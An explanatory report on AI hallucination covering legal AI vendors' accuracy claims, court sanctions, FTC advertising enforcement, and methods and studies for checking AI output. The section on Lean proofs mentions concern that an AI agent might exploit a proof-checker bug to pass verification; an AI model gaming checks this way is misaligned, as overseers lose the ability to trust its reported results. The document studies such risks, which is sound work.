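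The review covers only written marketing on the web, and Charlotin acknowledges that salespeople and trainers may have promised more. He also offers his own citation checker, so he stands to benefit if lawyers worry about errors. Even so, he calls people who cite the Stanford study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because the tools have become much better. He is equally dismissive of claims that current models never hallucinate.

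The old figures are still cited. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gave the 17–33% range in the present tense as the rate for legal research systems, citing the 2025 journal article. A reader who looked only at the publication date could easily miss that the researchers had run their questions a year before the article came out. When somebody presents an old test result as current, the claim can be plausible but wrong, even if the result was accurate at the time.

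"Trust but verify" is a more defensible promise, but it leaves the checking to the customer. If a memo cites 12 cases and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes two hours. The lawyer would have had to read those cases without AI too, so the tool may still save the time spent finding them and writing the first draft. But a customer who bought it because it was advertised as "hallucination-free" might have expected to save the two hours as well.

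### Lawyers who relied on the promises

Some lawyers have blamed vendors' assurances after filing invented material in court. In one American case, a lawyer quoted LexisNexis's paragraph about hallucination-free citations and said the company had given an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the Bar.

Another lawyer had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about invented cases. They told the court that Eve, a legal AI company, had given several presentations to the firm and assured staff that safeguards would "minimize hallucinations". This apparently reassured the lawyer, although it was a much weaker promise than eliminating them. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers are increasingly naming particular legal products when they explain such errors. Lawyers facing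 a penalty have a reason to blame somebody else, so these accounts are better evidence of what vendors said than of how carefully the lawyers would have checked without those assurances.

Courts still hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the appeals court said the risk of errors remained even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

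Charlotin began a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

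The total keeps growing, but Charlotin has logged fewer new cases each quarter in 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found only 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise because he relies partly on referrals and searches, which can turn up a decision months later. Meanwhile, lawyers' use of AI has increased. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline in cases holds, the kind of errors courts notice have probably become rarer relative to use.

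The database can't show which tools are safest. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and only 117 of them named a tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may be named most often simply because more people use it. Another 885 American entries involved people who represented themselves, many of whom had no access to a legal research product.

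Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", but he can only count errors that a court notices. A court is much more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real case described slightly wrongly. As better tools produce fewer invented cases, the number of entries could fall faster than the number of errors.

### When an advertisement needs evidence

American law prohibits deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the ban. Advertisers must also have substantiation, meaning adequate evidence for a factual claim when they make it. This rule addresses hype directly, because a company that advertises its product as 98% accurate based on a guess has broken the rule even if the guess later proves correct.

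To decide how much evidence an advertising claim needs, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "clinical tests", the company must have that proof. The standards for AI are still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), but the law firm expects companies to need information about how they trained and tested the model.

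Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable customer wouldn't rely on it as fact, and advertisers don't need evidence for it. In 2000 an American appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when the company used it beside specific comparisons with Pizza Hut's sauce and dough.

"98 percent accurate" and "hallucination-free" are factual claims because people can test them, while "trustworthy" is much closer to puffery. LexisNexis made its headline less false but harder to disprove when it replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy". Companies have an incentive to stick to vague praise, because publishing an error rate, as Harvey did, gives regulators and customers something to check.

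A literally true advertisement can still be deceptive, because the FTC considers the overall impression it makes on a reasonable member of its audience. If ordinary lawyers took "hallucination-free linked citations" to mean that the cases supported the answers, the phrase could mislead them even if every link opened a real case. A qualification further down the page would help the company only if readers noticed and understood it.

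The FTC applied these rules to DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

### An error rate for medical summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

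A company could support such a figure most simply by checking a random sample of summaries, but the sample would have to be very large. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is about e^(−np). To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 100,000, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, this would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work. Automated screening could reduce the work, but the company would need evidence that it caught almost every severe error.

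The result also depends on what counts as "severe". Pieces could have reported a very low rate of severe hallucinations and a much higher rate of all errors without contradicting itself. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertised such measurements, it would either explain what they meant and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing, saying it had stated its rate accurately.

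### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. At that rate, a customer who checked 100 such texts would get about 47 wrong results instead of the two implied by the advertisement. A teacher or editor who relied on the tool could falsely accuse many writers of using AI.

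The gap seems to have come from using the detector on kinds of text it wasn't built for. Workado said it had developed the detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The tool might have done much better on student essays. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, describes Workado's claim as covering all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, so a good result on essays alone wouldn't have substantiated it.

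Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's final order required the company to have reliable evidence for future claims about its detectors, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. The order included no payment, but each violation of it could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A penalty that begins only with the second offence gives a company little financial reason to test its product before first advertising it.

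### Reviews by the advertising industry

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, has reviewed AI claims by several large companies. It can't fine anyone, but companies usually follow its recommendations, and it can refer those that don't to the FTC.

In April 2025 the US National Advertising Division recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" for its Apple Intelligence features, because some had not been available when the advertised iPhones went on sale. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to comply. Google stopped using a 2023 video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond to live video and speech. Google had made the demonstration with still images and written prompts. Samsung dropped a claim that a refrigerator automatically recognised the food inside it.

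Microsoft advertised that up to 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. The reviewers agreed that the underlying study showed what users thought, but not that it measured productivity, and recommended that Microsoft change or drop the claim. The experiments on readers likewise suggest that users' confidence is poor evidence that a tool works.

### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

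The Trump administration has narrowed the FTC's work on AI but kept the rules against false advertising. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the agency to review past orders and withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". More than a dozen orders were open to review, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

The first order the FTC withdrew under the plan, in December 2025, was against Rytr, a writing service whose functions included generating customer reviews. The earlier complaint was that customers could use it to produce false reviews. The FTC's *Rytr Order* set the restrictions aside in the public interest. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency reasoned that nobody had shown that Rytr itself deceived people or had reason to know that its customers would.

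The withdrawal reduces a company's responsibility for offering a tool that can produce plausible falsehoods. It does not weaken the substantiation rule, because the Rytr case did not concern the company's claims about its product's accuracy. DiResta lists Workado among the cases that fit the FTC's current approach, which is to act against false statements about AI tools but not against the tools themselves.

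The largest recent cases concern products that allegedly had little in common with their advertisements. Cox Media Group and two other firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on people's conversations. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to anybody and that the firms were reselling email lists. The final orders of August 2026 require them to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). Air AI and its operators agreed to an $18 million judgment over allegedly false promises about earnings, refunds and product performance. By contrast, Pieces and Workado, whose cases concerned a stated error rate, did not have to pay anything.

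In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. Under the proposal, a company does not break the law merely because its AI system produces incorrect output. But it could be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely errors are, or if it designs the system to pursue undisclosed aims at the expense of accuracy. A disclosure would have to be clear and conspicuous, so a warning buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

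In legal research, the part about misrepresenting the likelihood of errors would cover a vendor that promised almost no hallucinations without good evidence. The part about undisclosed aims is more contentious because the FTC would need to decide when an answer had departed from the truth. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not become "the arbiter of truth" and urge the agency to return to ordinary consumer protection. A regulator can ask a company for the test behind a 98% claim without deciding which political or historical statements a chatbot should make.

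In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had told users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company committed to clearer warnings.

Canadian institutions have mostly acted against users. By 13 April 2026, courts and tribunals there had identified at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions since the start of 2024, according to National Magazine (2026). They found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of the decisions. The article objects that every institutional response has targeted the people who filed the citations and none has targeted the companies whose products generated them. Courts have a reason to start with filers, because filers can check citations before submitting them and judges can sanction them directly. But fining one lawyer does not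 correct an advertisement that thousands of others have read.

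## Tests of automatic checking

Readers who can't rely on a vendor's advertised accuracy can check each answer, partly with software. The software can open citations, search for each claim, ask the model the same question several times or have a second model review the answer. These methods catch many errors, but they often miss falsehoods that a model repeats every time or that other models also accept. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, but people still have to make sure that the proof is of the right statement.

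### Whether a cited source exists

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the sentence, or supports it but is wrong. The first failure is the easiest to test for, since a program only has to open the link.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten AI systems, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this rule, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. A few of those pages may have existed but disappeared before the archive saved them.

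The highest rate of invented links came from a "deep research" agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41, one or two of them invented. A long reference list is poor evidence of careful research.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for testing links before they finished an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool too, but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a paywall or a block on automated visitors stopped it. When the researchers opened unclassified links in a real browser, most of them worked.

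### Whether the source supports the sentence

After a program finds a working link, it still has to check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. The legal research tools, for example, linked to real cases that sometimes didn't support the answer. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Huang and Wu, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the system. Deep research made the answers less overconfident but still left many statements that their own sources did not support.

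Two 2026 audits of the AI Overviews in Google's search results produced very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the page, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

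Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and Google's AI Overview said to keep the child awake, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

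These figures don't show that Overviews got worse between April and September. The health questions averaged 44 words, and many were complicated, whereas trending searches are usually only a few words long. The two teams also divided the text differently and used different programs to judge support.

An answer can be fully supported by the pages it cites and still be wrong, because those pages can contain mistakes. It can also include a correct fact that the cited page lacks. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and those with better-supported statements were no more accurate.

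### Whether the source is reliable

The two audits of Overviews also differ on the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited websites were more credible on average than the others on the first page of results. In the health audit, the cited pages did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures, which included whether a page names its authors and gives its own references. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sources. A page can do well on all six measures and still be wrong, but they give a reader some way to judge it.

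Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim citing it. A model can misdescribe a good newspaper as easily as a poor blog, so choosing better sources would not fix unsupported claims.

Some sources may be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 queries. An AI-text detector classed about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on search analytics. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But if one model invents a fact and a website publishes it, a second model can cite that website, and the claim will pass a test of whether the source supports it. Claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, would have passed that test too.

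### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers split it into separate claims before checking. FActScore, introduced in 2023, did this for biographies by extracting "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information. SAFE followed in 2024 and covered other subjects. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extracts the claims, rewrites vague ones and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. It would rewrite "He moved there in 1990", for example, to name the person and the city. *ElementCheck* (2026) explains that SAFE then searches the web for each claim and judges from the results whether it is right.

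The VeriScore paper, which introduced a third method, argued that SAFE's relevance step also threw out many claims it should have checked. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each claim means.

How a program splits an answer into claims can change the score. Suppose a chatbot writes that Illingworth and Jack's 2018 paper on poetry proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Checked as a single claim, this is false and scores 0%. A program could instead extract four claims: that Illingworth and Jack wrote a paper, that it appeared in 2018, that it concerned poetry, and that it proved the 27% boost. Three of them are true, so the sentence scores 75%. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that a program can alter a claim while splitting the answer, and then check something the answer never stated.

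The judging step also makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a publicly available model that compares a statement with a source. On 100 statements that they also judged by hand, HallOumi agreed with the human judgment 81 times. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support that HallOumi had missed, so the researchers adjusted their estimate upwards. The other three errors are worse for a user who rechecks only flagged statements, because HallOumi had marked them as supported. If a program is right 81% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will judge every statement in a ten-statement answer correctly only about 12% of the time.

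Searching for every claim is slow, so newer systems search selectively. *EAVer* (2026) instructs a model to group claims by subject, rate its confidence in each one, and search only for groups that contain a claim of medium or low confidence. This avoids searches for well-known facts, but it lets through any false claim that the model rates with high confidence, unless a lower-rated claim in the same group triggers a search.

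Checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer leaves out. The health Overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, which included warning signs and next steps. An Overview could contain ten true statements about headaches and still omit the symptom that means someone should go to hospital.

When a report contains an unsupported statement, the developers of the system that wrote it also need to know where the error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies deep research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to each other. It separates statements that the notes don't support, which may be false, from statements that the notes support but the report doesn't cite properly, which may only need a better citation.

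### Asking the same question several times

A user can test an answer by asking the question again, which requires no source. If a model is guessing, its answers are likely to vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

Their program asks the model the same question ten times and changes only the random choices it makes while writing. Another language model then sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The program then calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are:

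semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c, and Σ means adding up the results for all clusters. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of sampled answers in that cluster. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated p(c) from the model's internal probabilities, but counting answers worked about as well and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. If all ten answers agree, there is one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum of about 2.30.

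Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they measured variation in exact wording instead of meaning, the figure was 69%.

The method can raise false alarms when the answers differ only in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

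A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0, just like one that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors, which can arise when the training text repeats a common misconception.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. When errors varied, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer than for a right one 82–92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was only 36–54%, which is no better than guessing. This almost follows from the definition, because unanimous answers have the lowest possible entropy.

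The researchers also compared models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more. If this pattern continues in today's much larger models, repeating the question will catch a smaller share of their mistakes. Neither paper tested models from 2026. Repeating the question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, whereas a model trained with a calibration reward can output a confidence estimate with a single answer.

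### Review by a second model

A second model can catch some errors that the first one consistently makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. They used this finding to build a better detector, which combined signals from inside both models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found less encouraging results. On one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random picks would match a third of the time. The 60% doesn't contradict the 9.6%, because it leaves out questions that the second model got right. The study also found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and between more accurate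 models. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review by having Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and plant five errors in each. Claude and GPT-5.4 then reviewed them in new sessions, without seeing the conversation in which Claude wrote them.

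| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair did best, but both of its reviewers missed the other 65 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 comparable errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different ones. Song counted an error as found if a program matched it to a reviewer's comment. The totals are approximate because Song did not check those matches by hand.

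The reviewers also raised many false alarms, so a writer who accepted every correction would introduce new errors. Only about 30% of their comments matched a planted error, though some of the others may have pointed to real faults that Song hadn't planted. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another developer flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from that model's training data.

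Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both will accept 4%. If ρ is 0.36, both will accept 9.8%. Choosing a less similar model, with a ρ of 0.26, reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2%. In this example, a user therefore gains more from more accurate models than from less similar ones.

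Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in this example among 15 models whose weights anyone can download, and found averages of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

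Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts.

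Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote.

Agreement among models can still be good evidence on hard questions with definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous but wrong on about 2% of 198 science problems. The errors came from shared conventions, such as reporting the energy change of a chemical reaction per mole when the problem required something else. Adding another model that had learned the same convention would not have exposed the mistake.

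### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a reviewer's judgment by writing it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). They write the theorem as a formal statement and then write the proof as code, often using results from Mathlib, a large library of verified mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. The kernel would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code.

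The Riemann hypothesis shows how much automatic checking can achieve. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months, but Lean's community certified it the next day.

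The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for the community's confidence:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof and accepted it.

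*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results without finding an error.

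Using several checkers protects against faults in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models got very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

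### What people still have to check

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people had in mind, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference warns. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

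People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only even values of n, for example, a valid proof could pass every check and still leave the theorem unproved for all other values of n.

Papers can also come with Lean code for something other than their main result. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of its October theorems, but Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

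Checking a statement can take a lot of expert work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Confirming that its statement is right would mean checking about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

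A verified proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language, but it still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet have a complete, readable account of why.

### Which check suits which claim

The table matches common kinds of claim with a suitable check.

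| Claim | Suitable check | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | Open the link | The source doesn't support the sentence |
| A document contains a statement | Compare the statement with the document | The document is wrong |
| A biography or report is accurate | Search for each claim | Important facts are missing, or websites repeat the same falsehood |
| A short answer with no source | Ask again and compare meanings | The model always gives the same wrong answer |
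| A program or long text has no faults | Have a second, capable model review it | Both models miss the fault |
| A theorem is true | Check a proof in Lean | The formal statement isn't the intended one |

Most everyday claims have no formal check because they depend on facts about the world that nobody can derive from axioms. Lean could confirm that Gap's profit margin follows from its sales and costs, but someone would have to copy those numbers correctly from the financial report, and the report would have to be right. To check whether gouda makes up half of the world's cheese consumption, a person needs trade and production figures and a decision about which cheeses count as gouda. A medical diagnosis depends on examining the patient. For claims like these, software can find and compare evidence, but somebody has to judge whether it is good enough.

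## Evidence on checking by people and organisations

People who compare an AI answer with its source can catch most of its errors, even if they aren't experts. In one experiment, people who did this caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers, while people who read a second AI's explanation caught fewer than half. But checking takes time, and workers seem to check less carefully when they don't expect to be held responsible for mistakes. General warnings that a chatbot can be wrong seem to have little effect.

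### Which claims to check

Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 20 claims, each 97% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A check that catches and corrects 80% of errors lowers the chance of an error in each claim from 3% to 0.6%. The chance that the whole report is right then rises to 0.994²⁰, or about 89%.

Errors often come in groups, because a model that misreads one document may get several claims wrong. For the same average number of errors per report, grouping means that more reports have no errors and the faulty ones contain more.

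Checking every claim is often a poor use of time. Suppose a report about a medicine makes 20 claims, and each check takes ten minutes and has a 2.4% chance of catching an error. An error in the claim about the dose or the claim about who must not take the medicine would do $10,000 of harm, while an error in any of the other 18 would do $100. Checking those two claims takes 20 minutes and prevents an average of $480 of harm. Checking the other 18 takes three hours and prevents an average of about $43.

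After someone checks only the two important claims, the chance that the whole report is right is still just 57%, but the expected harm falls from $654 to $174. Non-experts can often use this method, because it is easier to tell how much damage a wrong dose would do than whether the dose is wrong.

### General warnings

Chatbots usually carry a disclaimer. In January 2026, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Researchers in Germany tested a similar warning in October 2023. They showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

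The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers (differences of about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations). People who saw the disclaimer rated the chatbot about 0.2 standard deviations less objective, but the researchers had decided in advance that anything below 0.3 was too small to matter. People's trust was much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

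Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had noticed the information on data sources. Excluding these participants did not produce a significant effect either, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

The chatbot's answers in this experiment were correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. Evidence that a disclaimer helps would have to show that it makes people reject more false answers without rejecting as many true ones. A warning under every answer is unlikely to do this, because it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues found better results when the doubt in an answer's wording matched the model's own confidence.

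### Opening the source

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking an answer against its source. In the study, 162 Americans from the general public each judged 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers made the wrong answers by asking a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and editing them to look as detailed as the right ones.

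One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a search program picked as the best match for the answer. The last group had only an AI model's explanation of the answer.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. These averages allow an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught. If people accept a share A of all answers and judge a share C correctly, and 30% of the answers are wrong, then

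share of wrong answers caught = (0.3 + C − A)/0.6

The last column of the table applies each group's result to the report with 20 claims, assuming that people correct every error they catch.

| What people had | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Chance that all 20 claims are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 89% |
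| AI explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 2% | 70% |

People given the explanation spent about 20 seconds less per answer than people given the article, but missed more than twice as many errors. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the article. They did not trust the explanation itself more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

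The paragraphs look like the best compromise, but they also led people to reject more right answers. In a report where only 3% of claims are wrong, someone with this false-alarm rate would, for every 20 claims, reject about three correct ones and catch half an error on average. Rejected claims therefore need a closer look before anyone deletes them. People might also catch fewer errors when errors are this rare, because they would expect fewer.

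The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, however, people with the full article did better than people with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs may leave out something that a reader needs to judge a summary.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. They had instructed this explaining model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows the danger of presenting an argument for an answer as a check on it. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer.

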